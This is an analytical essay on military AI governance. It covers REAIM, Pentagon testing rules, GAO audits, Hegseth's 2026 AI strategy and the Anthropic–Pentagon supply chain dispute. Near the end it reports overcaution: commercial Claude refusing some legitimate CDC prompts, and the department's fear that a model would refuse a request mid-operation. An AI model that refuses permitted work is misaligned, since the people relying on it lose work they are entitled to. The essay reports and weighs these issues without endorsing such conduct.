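A large group of endorsing states already had a policy when they endorsed. NATO adopted its principles for responsible use of AI in 2021, and Steene and Jenks describe the one on bias as very similar to the Declaration's. Most of the NATO members on Spain's list had therefore accepted much the same ideas years earlier. Britain published a defence AI policy in 2022. The consultations suggest that policies often came first elsewhere too. A number of states told Afina that already having a policy or general position was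 a key reason they could endorse a REAIM document, while states without one said the lack of it held them back. These states were describing a selection effect, which researchers usually have to infer from data.

Other policies came after an endorsement. Japan endorsed the Political Declaration in November 2023, and its defence ministry published a basic policy on AI the following July. In Africa, many of the strategies and drafts that states described to Afina dated from 2024 and 2025. Participants credited the REAIM consultations of 2024 with raising awareness and prompting work in their own countries. Some also said the REAIM documents had informed guidelines for their armed forces and their legal reviews of new weapons.

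The timing is consistent with an effect on national policy, but also with other causes. Governments around the world were writing AI strategies in those years, after chatbots had drawn public attention to the technology and the war in Ukraine had shown some of its military uses. South Korea and Spain, both REAIM hosts, also funded the study, and the states that praised the REAIM process did so at its own consultations. Afina reports their praise without naming them, so readers cannot compare their claims with their policies.

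A rough comparison with non-signatories supports the same conclusion. Afina lists eight countries whose national AI strategies came up in the consultations, some of them general strategies that may also apply to the armed forces. Spain's list of states endorsing the latest REAIM document includes Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines, but not Azerbaijan, Egypt, India, Kazakhstan or Vietnam. Governments evidently write such strategies without endorsing the document. Spillover is still possible, because states could attend the consultations and borrow ideas without signing anything.

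A ministry's policy that cited a declaration or copied its wording, as the UN mission in the Central African Republic did with the guidelines on schools, would be better evidence. The participants' claim that the texts "informed" their work is weaker. Links between international documents are much clearer. The 2026 REAIM document cites both UN resolutions on military AI, the Global Commission's report, and its own two predecessors.

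A state that sets out to follow the texts still has to choose what to put in its policy, and two ministries that both promise "appropriate and rigorous testing" could write very different rules. At each consultation, Afina's institute ran an exercise in which participants voted on the assurances they would want when buying three kinds of military AI. In West Asia and the Middle East, many wanted the supplier to hand over maintenance completely, though many of them admitted that they lacked the staff to maintain advanced systems. Almost nobody there voted for review by an independent third party. European and North American participants were open to outside review and showed little interest in a full handover.

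### Shared norms or consensus without constraint

The favourable view of this record rests mainly on what smaller states gained. Most of the states in the consultations expected to buy military AI rather than build it, and many said they lacked money, infrastructure and trained people. A ready-made list of measures and a meeting with foreign officials who have used them could save their ministries years of work. Horowitz and Kahn argue on similar grounds that countries such as the Netherlands, South Korea and Spain should continue without waiting for the United States or China, because armed forces are already fielding AI under patchy policies or none. At A Coruña, UNIDIR and the UN human rights office also launched voluntary guidelines for companies that supply military AI, which UNIDIR (2026) presents as an aid to government procurement.

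A declaration can have these effects without restraining anyone. Sceptics object that armed forces with advanced AI can endorse such texts and carry on unchanged. Horowitz and Kahn themselves describe the typical REAIM promises as "common-sense commitments". Afina found that governments disagreed on what "responsible" meant. Some wanted the talks to prevent AI from making weapons more lethal, while others thought that developing and using military AI was itself responsible if it stayed within international law. A document that both groups can endorse is unlikely to restrict either much.

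The evidence for the favourable view is thin and consists mostly of what officials told their hosts, but it suggests some influence on states that were still writing their first policies. No comparable evidence exists for the countries with the most advanced forces. The United States wrote the Declaration from its own rules and then abandoned the meetings. Russia opposed the UN resolution, and China has endorsed none of these texts since 2023. Just Security concluded before the A Coruña summit that, unless China stepped forward, no major military power would be strongly engaged in REAIM. If any promise about military AI has constrained these countries, it would have to be narrower than these texts.

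### Human control over nuclear weapons

In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement covered only that decision and omitted the usual qualifier "appropriate". The position was not new for the United States, which had endorsed the Seoul Blueprint, with its passage on human involvement, two months earlier. The February 2023 version of the Political Declaration had also contained a similar line, but the November 2023 version dropped it.

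China had refused to endorse the Blueprint largely because of that passage, but by November it was willing to make a similar statement alongside the American president. Perhaps its leaders had changed their minds, or perhaps they had disliked the Blueprint's exact wording or preferred to deal with Washington directly. Whatever the reason, the Lima statement changed China's public position, whereas most of these texts have not demonstrably changed that of any major power.

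Neither the United States nor China has built on the Lima statement at the UN. In 2025 the General Assembly passed a resolution, introduced by Mexico, on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command systems. According to RSIS, every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained. The United States and China thus passed up an obvious chance to repeat their promise in a wider forum. Withholding support for the resolution does not retract the promise, since a government can want a human to decide whether to use nuclear weapons and still refuse to let the UN discuss its command systems.

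China's new willingness to sign also does not prove that it has changed how it runs its forces. Neither country had announced a plan to let a machine order a nuclear strike, so the commitment to keep a human in charge may only restate existing practice. Outsiders cannot inspect the command systems to find out. The Lima statement also does not specify how much of the work leading up to the decision AI may do. If software picked out the threat and drew up the options, a president with a few minutes to respond to a warning would still be the one giving the order.

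## Military purchasing and testing

A principle such as "rigorous testing" can change the AI systems that armed forces buy only if an official writes it into one of the purchasing documents. Almost all the public evidence on whether officials do this comes from the United States, where congressional auditors can question programme staff and publish the answers.

### From requirement to fielding

Suppose an army wants software that finds military vehicles in drone video and passes their positions to an artillery unit. Most defence ministries would take such a system through roughly these steps.

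| Step | What officials decide | What "rigorous testing" could change |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | What the software must do | Officials name the conditions, such as night and smoke, and the highest error rate they will accept |
| Solicitation | What bidders must submit | Bidders hand over earlier test results, and poor ones count against them |
| Contract | What the supplier owes | The supplier gets paid only after passing trials, and must retest after each update |
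| Test plan | How many trials to hold, where, and who runs them | Testers from outside the programme run enough trials to measure the error rate |
| Weapons review | Whether the system is lawful and meets policy | Reviewers withhold approval until they have seen the results |
| Fielding | Which units may use it, and for what | Units use the software only for tasks it passed, and keep checking its performance |

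A vague requirement is hard to correct later. If a ministry requires only that software "identifies vehicles", a supplier can meet the requirement with a good demonstration on a clear day, and the testers have no agreed standard for failing the software. By the time the software reaches the reviewers, the ministry has spent the money and a unit is waiting for delivery.

Rigorous testing is also expensive, because it takes many trials to show that an error rate is low. Suppose the army will accept the software only if it mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one less than once in 100 times. If the true error rate is p, the chance of getting through n independent trials without a mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.01, that chance first drops below 5 per cent at 299 trials, so the testers need 299 trials in a row without a mistake before they can be reasonably confident. Thirty trials without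 a mistake would rule out only error rates above about 10 per cent. If the supplier then replaces the software with a new version, the results apply only to the version the army no longer uses.

### What Directive 3000.09 demands

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, its main rule on autonomous weapons, covers those that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in DefenseScoop, 2023). The directive is more specific than the Political Declaration about what "rigorous" means. Programme teams must verify the software, test the weapon under realistic conditions, look for unanticipated behaviour, and test again when the system changes. The directive also requires AI in weapons to follow the department's ethical principles, which gives those principles more force for weapons than for other software.

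The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* describes a senior review required in addition to the ordinary weapons review. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve a weapon before formal development. Before fielding, the vice chairman and the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment must approve it. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need".

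Many systems never reach these officials because the directive exempts weapons that engage only targets a human has selected, as well as certain supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming attacks. The hypothetical vehicle-finder would probably avoid the senior review too, because an artillery officer still decides what to fire at. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that the Pentagon should treat the software linking sensors to weapons as a weapon system itself. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers updating the existing definitions. The choice matters for testing because software that influences thousands of strikes may face less scrutiny than a single drone that picks its own target.

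Nobody outside the Pentagon can tell whether the senior review has ever stopped or altered a weapon. Breaking Defense quotes an official statement implying that no system had yet been required to undergo it. That would mean either that no proposed lethal weapon had enough autonomy to require the review, or that the deputy secretary had waived it for those that did. After the 2023 revision, the Pentagon declined to tell DefenseScoop whether particular weapons had undergone the review.

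The directive seems to have influenced one decision, though not as intended. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* describes an army colonel developing counter-drone technology who believed the policy forbade him to build in autonomy. In fact, the directive allowed these applications and expressly exempted them from the senior review. So a rule can hold back work that it permits if people misunderstand it. The case also supports the complaint, common in the Pentagon today, that caution about AI slows useful work.

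### A revision on a deadline

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. No update appears to have become public by early December, though the department could have approved one without releasing it.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for "rigorous security and functionality measures", including testing and evaluation, and for AI that is reliable and controllable. It gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. But it also blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and replaces President Biden's 2024 memorandum on the same subject. It does not mention the Political Declaration.

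The timing of the directive's revision has drawn attention to how American forces already use AI. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* connects the debate with recent operations in Venezuela and Iran, where the Pentagon deployed AI-powered systems, and notes that the directive contains no specific testing protocols for the technology. In questions about the revision, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon whether its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff dedicated to limiting civilian harm during development, testing and fielding.

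Military doctrine may soon make the senior review more important. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" for such systems but does not supply any. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. If that changes, more weapons will fall within the directive's definition, and senior reviewers will have more to do unless the revision narrows their role.

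Congress may settle part of this by law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate draft of the annual defence bill contains rules on autonomous weapons, while a House committee's version would require the Pentagon to cover many of the same issues when it updates the directive. As of July, neither version had a clear path to final passage.

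The revision will be the best available test of whether the Declaration restrains the United States, which wrote it. If officials weakened the review and nobody objected that the United States had promised more than 50 other states senior oversight, the promise would seem to have had no effect. If the review survives, the reason may be Congress or the armed forces' own dislike of unreliable weapons rather than the Declaration.

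### The ethical principles and what auditors found

Most AI that the Pentagon buys is not an autonomous weapon, so the relevant rules are the department's five ethical principles of 2020. A 2021 department memo developed these into six tenets on oversight, verification, monitoring and cooperation with allies. The department also built an online toolkit, which it later showed to other endorsing states, and set up a Responsible AI Division to help teach staff how to apply the tenets.

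In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, published a rare check on how the Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI work in practice. GAO surveyed one official from each of 10 AI projects, out of more than 300 under way at the Pentagon. The projects included tools to identify targets and process surveillance (NPR, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, KJZZ, 2026).

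Most of the people involved had taken "at least initial steps" to follow the tenets. But four of the 10 officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment, and six said their teams had identified risks in using it in operations. Some of the projects were at an early stage, so a few of these gaps may close. Ten projects are too few to estimate a percentage for the whole department, and officials who judge their own work have some reason to rate it favorably.

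The answer about requirements is the most worrying of these, because a principle missing from the first document has to be added to a later one. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, explained why the tenets are weak: "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day". An instruction would bind programme staff more firmly than a memo.

GAO found that the Responsible AI Division had filled only three of the 10 posts authorised in 2023, and that the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest. Officials told GAO that better access to experts on the guidelines would help them. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to address the understaffing and define the responsibilities of its AI oversight office, but had carried out neither by 22 October.

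The tenets predate the Political Declaration, so the Declaration cannot have caused any good they did. The tenets may have influenced the projects, but GAO's survey is not enough to tell, because it covers a single point in time and has no comparable group of projects outside the tenets. The empty posts are better evidence of how much the department would give up for responsible AI, since filling them would have cost very little by Pentagon standards. It is unknown what programme teams would do without the tenets, because the department has not formally withdrawn them.

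GAO had earlier warned about the Pentagon's AI purchasing. It found that some parts of the department were writing their own informal resources for buying AI, and concluded that buyers needed department-wide guidance, according to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*. The Pentagon agreed. A wider GAO review covered 13 AI acquisitions at the Pentagon and three civilian agencies, and examined how ready the agencies were to share what they had learned about buying AI.

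According to the Institute for Law & AI, the defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses and department-wide guidelines for buying future ones. Congress thought it necessary to legislate even though auditors had already recommended department-wide guidance and the department had agreed.

### The cuts to the test office

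Independent testers are the most likely to tell a commander that a system does not work. The Pentagon's office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees tests of major weapons under realistic combat conditions and is independent of the services that buy them.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30. He also eliminated all but one of its senior executive posts and ended its contractor support within seven days, according to the GAO findings in Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. In his memo, he projected savings of $300 million a year and promised a more lethal, ready and efficient force. The office sent six rounds of layoff notices between June and October. A stopgap spending law then paused layoffs across the government in November, and staffing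 partly recovered.

The cuts to DOT&E leave fewer people without a stake in a programme to design trials, observe them and report when a system fails. The number of trials may not fall, because the services have their own test organisations. Testing has probably suffered, but no public figures compare how many AI systems the Pentagon tested before and after the cuts, or how thoroughly it tested them.

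The United States endorsed the Declaration throughout. Its promise of "appropriate and rigorous" testing did not prevent the cuts, and Hegseth could argue that a staff of 30 civilians was appropriate. A spending law unrelated to AI stopped the layoffs. This is fairly strong evidence that the Declaration does not restrain the country that wrote it, although it was never likely to restrain a government that had broken off the Declaration's meetings that same year.

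The military can test weapons and still deliver them quickly. A GAO report of December 2025 made 13 recommendations for improving the Pentagon's testing policies, and *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) presents them as a way to get weapons to troops sooner. Faults are usually cheaper to fix when testers find them early, before soldiers do.

### The January 2026 strategy

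The current leadership's clearest statement on AI is a six-page memorandum that Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026. It was one of three issued that day, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a guide for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight. (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) In the memorandum, the Department of War (2026) sets these deadlines, among others.

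| Deadline | What must happen |
|---|---|
| 30 days (8 February) | Each service and command picks at least three AI projects to speed up |
| 90 days (9 April) | The chief digital and AI office sets benchmarks for "model objectivity" as a main criterion for buying models |
| 180 days (8 July) | Every contract for AI services includes standard "any lawful use" language |
| Six months (9 July) | Seven leading projects give their first demonstrations with users |
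| 30 days after any new model's public release | The department can deploy the model, and suppliers' ability to support this is a main buying criterion |

None of the strategy's deadlines is for finishing a test. The strategy calls for criteria for "robust experimentation" but sets no date for them. It also calls for measures of speed, usage and "mission impact", and future funding is to depend mainly on usage and impact. Mission impact could include errors, but the strategy does not require anyone to count them.

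A list of possible "blockers" to remove includes "test and evaluation and certification", along with contracting and hiring. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. On its face, this power covers the ethical principles and much of the department's testing policy. It might extend to Directive 3000.09, although the directive lets only the deputy secretary waive its senior review. The board could also waive legal reviews of weapons, because the United States has not joined the First Additional Protocol and conducts these reviews under its own policy. The board cannot waive the law of war or the testing that Congress requires for major weapons. There seems to be no public list of its waivers.

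The department sees military AI as a race that an enemy will win if it adapts faster, and concludes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not behave quite as intended. Commercial models improve within months, so a lengthy approval process can leave soldiers with a worse and less reliable tool than civilians have. In a speech that January, Hegseth complained of committee cycles "measured in months and years". Delay can lead to deaths in war. But the strategy gives no estimate of either risk, and it does not distinguish between a program that drafts memos and one that finds targets, though the balance of risks must differ between them.

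The 30-day rule is the hardest to reconcile with testing. Directive 3000.09 calls for new trials when a weapon's software changes. A team that needed 299 clean trials for its vehicle-finder would have to repeat them for each new model, possibly several times a year. Automated tests could cover some of this work, but trials with real vehicles and smoke take time. The strategy indicates that the department would rather a programme manager choose an untested new model than a tested old one.

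### "Any lawful use"

The contract language may matter more than everything else in the strategy, because a court can enforce a contract. The department wants models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". It argues in effect that elected officials and the law should decide how the armed forces use a tool, and that a supplier should not. (The same standard was at the centre of its dispute with Anthropic.)

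The standard creates a less familiar problem for testing, because a licence for every lawful use covers many uses that neither the army nor the developer has tried. The Declaration asks states to give each system well-defined uses and to test it for those uses, and a developer tests mainly for uses it expects and allows. The software may also be bad at some lawful uses. The army can still solve this by listing the permitted uses in its own test plan, as happened at the fielding stage in the example above. The clause makes that plan more important, but the department has been cutting the staff who check such plans.

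It is unclear whether the standard clause is now in every contract. According to a law-firm note on LexBlog, the department had not yet released the language, and it seems not to have published it since. By contrast, on the civilian side, the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, first drafted a clause that would have let the government use a contractor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose", but pulled back from that in the version it released for comment in June 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

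The strategy came after the United States stopped running the Declaration's meetings, but the change of administration probably led to both. The memorandum does not mention the Declaration.

### Quick approvals and tests in combat

Hegseth took the same approach to counter-drone weapons in a memo signed on 28 September 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should finish a weapons review within 10 days of getting the information they need. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. If tests indicate low or manageable risk, officials are to issue interim approvals while the longer paperwork continues. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that Hegseth reissued the guidance in November, so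 some of these terms may have changed.

Much of the memo is reasonable. Repeating an identical safety review wastes time while drones are attacking a base, and the memo counts a purchase as a success only if operators can use the system lawfully and safely. But it gives busy reviewers an incentive to approve requests. An official who rejects one must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force, while ExecutiveGov describes no such duty for an official who approves one.

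Two days later Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command. Autonomous systems will be tested in realistic exercises and, "when possible, combat" to show which to expand quickly, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that leaders of the preparatory effort have since set near-term deadlines for establishing it.

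Hegseth cited Ukraine as proof that forces must adapt quickly, and no test range fully reproduces an enemy who jams signals and changes tactics each week. Yet some errors are hard to measure in combat. A drone crew knows at once if it misses, but may never learn that the truck it destroyed belonged to a farmer. Under Directive 3000.09, senior officials are also supposed to approve a weapon before it is fielded, and testing in combat postpones part of the test until afterward. If the first real trial takes place in battle, those officials have much less evidence on which to base their decision.

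The department can still write strict rules. An instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 requires programmers to treat AI-written code as unverified. The code must go through the same or similar review and security testing as code written by hand, and a person must approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions (MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*). Teams must also record which models they used. These rules cover how the Pentagon writes software rather than how it tests AI weapons, but they are much more exact than the tenets. They probably come from the department's long experience of insecure software, and nothing suggests that an international declaration influenced them.

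### Britain and Japan

Britain and Japan have endorsed the Political Declaration, and each later published detailed rules for its own programme teams. The British rules are in JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence manual on dependable AI, the first part of which was published in November 2024. Each main branch of the ministry must have a senior officer responsible for AI, and project teams must assess and record a system's risks throughout its life. The manual binds the ministry's staff, but it binds suppliers only to the extent that project teams write its requirements into contracts.

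Japan's defence ministry issued guidelines on AI in defence equipment in June 2025. They apply during research and development, before the ministry has paid for production. Officials first classify each project as high or low risk, depending on how the AI affects the equipment's destructive power. High-risk projects then face a legal and policy review, meant to exclude lethal weapons that operate without human involvement, followed by a technical review. Contractors will have to supply much of the technical evidence.

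As written, the Japanese guidelines come closest to what the Declaration's drafters presumably wanted. Japan endorsed the Declaration, had little earlier policy on military AI, and created a review that could stop a project before development. The timing is consistent with the Declaration having influenced the guidelines, but Japan had also long been reluctant to build fully autonomous lethal weapons, which could also explain them. The British manual is weaker evidence of influence because it implements ethical principles that the ministry adopted in 2022, before the Declaration existed.

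Neither country appears to have published a case in which these rules changed, delayed or stopped a purchase, so the only evidence is policy documents. These don't show what either ministry has given up to follow the rules. Neither ministry has withdrawn the rules, so nobody can observe what teams would do without them. Either ministry might still have refused systems privately. A ministry that rejected a targeting system for failing its tests would have little reason to announce it, since doing so would embarrass the supplier and reveal to adversaries what its forces lack.

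## Developers' limits on military use and the Pentagon's response

Some developers also restrict military work through their usage policies. In 2026, the US Defense Department treated one company's insistence on two such limits as a threat to national security.

### Limits in a contract and limits in a model

Suppose the vehicle-finding software from the earlier example runs on a general-purpose model whose usage policy forbids weapons that fire without human approval. The contractor that builds the software must accept the policy to get the model, and it writes the same limit into its contract with the army. The developer's rule becomes a term of purchase, which the army can negotiate, accept or avoid by buying elsewhere. If an officer later ignores the rule, the software keeps running, though the developer may be able to cancel or sue.

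If the developer has trained the model to refuse to pick targets, this technical restriction may block a request even when the contract allows it, and the army learns this only in testing or in use.

Anthropic's model, Claude, had both kinds of limit. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes three layers of protection in the commercial version: training that shapes Claude's behaviour, safeguards that detect and sometimes block harmful activity, and a usage policy. In Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, the safeguards only scored prompts for risk. They could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores. The usage policy that applied to the department was also looser than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited mass surveillance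 of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court calls this "a purely contractual limit", because Anthropic could neither see how the department used Claude nor enforce the policy technically.

A model trained to refuse dangerous tasks can also refuse legitimate ones. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit federal appeals court notes that Anthropic has blocked Claude from tasks such as making biological or nuclear weapons. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The government's lawyers repeatedly cited this incident, although it involved neither of the two military limits.

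### How OpenAI, Meta and Google loosened their rules

OpenAI removed the general ban on military use from its usage policy in January 2024 but kept bans on developing weapons and on harming people. The company said that it wanted clearer rules and that some national security work fitted its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was already working on with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

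In November 2024, Meta made an exception to its licence, which forbids military use, to let US defence agencies and their contractors use its Llama models. It argued that American open models serve American security and should become the world standard ahead of Chinese ones. Days earlier, news reports had described researchers linked to China's military building on a Llama model without permission. Meta could do little to enforce its licence against them because anyone can download Llama.

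Google promised in June 2018 not to build AI for weapons, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone video. It removed the promise in February 2025. Two of its executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, cited a global race for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead.

OpenAI and Google then took on military work. In December 2024 OpenAI partnered with the weapons maker Anduril to improve defences against drones. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google each won one of the four large Pentagon agreements. That December the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, an AI platform for its staff, with Google's Gemini as the first model.

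The order of events is only weak evidence that the policy changes caused the contracts. OpenAI had to lift its general ban before it could openly take on much of this work, but the prospect of the work may be why it lifted the ban. Google had a share of a large Pentagon cloud contract from 2022, when its promise on weapons still stood. Anthropic won another of the July 2025 agreements with its two limits in force, so at that point a company could evidently refuse some military uses and still get a contract.

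Google's promise may have had some effect while it lasted. In October 2018 the company withdrew from the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because, it said, it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some of the required security certifications. The staff protest better explains Google's earlier decision not to renew its Maven contract, which it made a few days before publishing the promise. The Pentagon continued both projects with other suppliers.

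### The dispute with Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for classified work and, according to the California court, did not see Anthropic's limits on use as a security risk. In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses", a standard that Hegseth's January 2026 strategy extended to all AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

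Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the company's limits on weapons and surveillance in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On weapons, he argued that Claude could not yet do the job reliably and that a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things that "existing law was not written to address". A promise to stay within the law does not answer this objection, since he was pointing to gaps in the law.

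Two incidents made the department more suspicious. Michael says that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of the limits. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation while talking to one of the department's software suppliers. According to the conservative news site RedState, news reports that Anthropic put in the court record identify the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January (*DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026)). Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to this use, and the government named no step the company had taken to stop it.

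Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second that it is essential. Anthropic rewrote its safety framework that month but kept the two limits, and on 26 February Amodei said publicly that the company could not "in good conscience" agree.

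The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the military and some others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally determined, under two statutes, that Anthropic posed a supply chain risk. Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning Michael had emailed Amodei about draft contract terms, saying "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude.

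### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges under one of the two statutes involved must go directly to the D.C. Circuit. Congress passed the older statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, when it feared that foreign enemies would tamper with military electronics. The newer one, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from a 2018 Act on supply chain security across the government. The two statutes define supply chain risk in similar terms, with a few important differences in wording.

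| | California court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they may do | Sabotage, maliciously add functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Must the motive be bad? | Yes | No |
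| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for its criticism | The department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Chance to respond | Anthropic should have had one first | The chance it had afterwards was enough |
| Result | The court struck down the designation and the wider bans | The department may exclude Claude from its supply chain |

Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the two-judge majority in Washington, held that a company that trains a model to refuse certain tasks is manipulating it, whatever the company's reasons. He had no reason to doubt that Anthropic acted "with noble intentions", as RedState quotes him. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the newer statute required malicious intent as well, according to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). That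 reading is plausible because "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage, though Congress put "maliciously" before only one item.

The statutes' wording explains how a designation could fail under one and survive under the other, but not why the courts disagreed about free speech when they were judging the same events. The California court relied partly on a memo in which Michael wrote that the risk grew as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. The D.C. Circuit thought the failed negotiation was enough to explain the exclusion, and it may have been, because Hegseth had tied his threat to a contract term and a deadline. But the majority also found "no causal connection" between Anthropic's speech and the designation, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). That finding is hard to accept, because the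 department's own memo held the company's statements to the press against it.

The courts also differed on how far Anthropic could interfere with Claude. In California, the government dropped its claim that the company had secret access to deployed models and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. According to the California account, Anthropic cannot patch a deployed model the way companies patch ordinary software. It has to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before approving it. The D.C. majority, however, thought it was enough that Anthropic trains each model before the department receives it.

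Neither case is over. On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing, arguing that the panel had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). Former CIA director Leon Panetta was among those who supported the request (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed it on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major rulings in the executive's favour since 2018. The government has also appealed in the California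 case, and that appeal was still open as of October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*).

Both rulings apply for now. The California ruling protects Anthropic from the government-wide ban and from Hegseth's order that military contractors cut all ties with it. The Washington ruling lets the department keep Claude out of its own systems and contracts. Contractors may therefore still use Claude in unrelated commercial work, according to a law-firm note on Mondaq. As of 19 October, the department had not posted the formal order it needs to apply the exclusion broadly, according to Steptoe. After the September ruling, however, a spokesperson told MeriTalk that the department itself "has ceased the use of Anthropic products."

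### May a supplier refuse?

Anthropic's best argument is that a developer knows where its product fails. Amodei told the department that his proposals came from understanding "how these particular models behave" and not from second-guessing how it ran operations. An aircraft maker can likewise publish a maximum speed without directing air force operations. The Political Declaration's measures on defined uses and testing rest on a similar idea. A developer that has not tested a model for autonomous killing has good reason to say so, and a buyer that knows the limit can plan around it. Amodei also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

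The reliability argument is weaker for surveillance. Even if Claude could reliably assemble files on millions of Americans, Anthropic would still object. Its objection is a political judgement about what the law should forbid, and the department can fairly reply that voters did not choose Anthropic to make that judgement.

The department's case also rests on the fact that a commander can't stop in the middle of an operation to ask a company for permission, and that the terms of the ban are open to dispute. It is unclear, for example, whether "lethal autonomous warfare" includes a system that picks which incoming aircraft to shoot down, and officers who are unsure may hesitate to use software that would have worked. The D.C. Circuit gave weight to this kind of doubt, noting that the disagreement over an operation abroad had left the department uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed.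 I find this more convincing than the talk of sabotage, because even a limit that exists only on paper can cause delay.

The department also feared that Claude itself would refuse a request during an operation and that people would die as a result. Testing can reduce that risk but not remove it. By the formula used for the vehicle-finder, a model must answer 2,995 prompts in a row without refusing before testers can be reasonably confident that it refuses less than once in 1,000 prompts. A computer can send that many prompts fairly cheaply, so this test is easier to run than 299 trials with real vehicles. But the result holds only for requests like those in the test, and some requests made in war are unusual.

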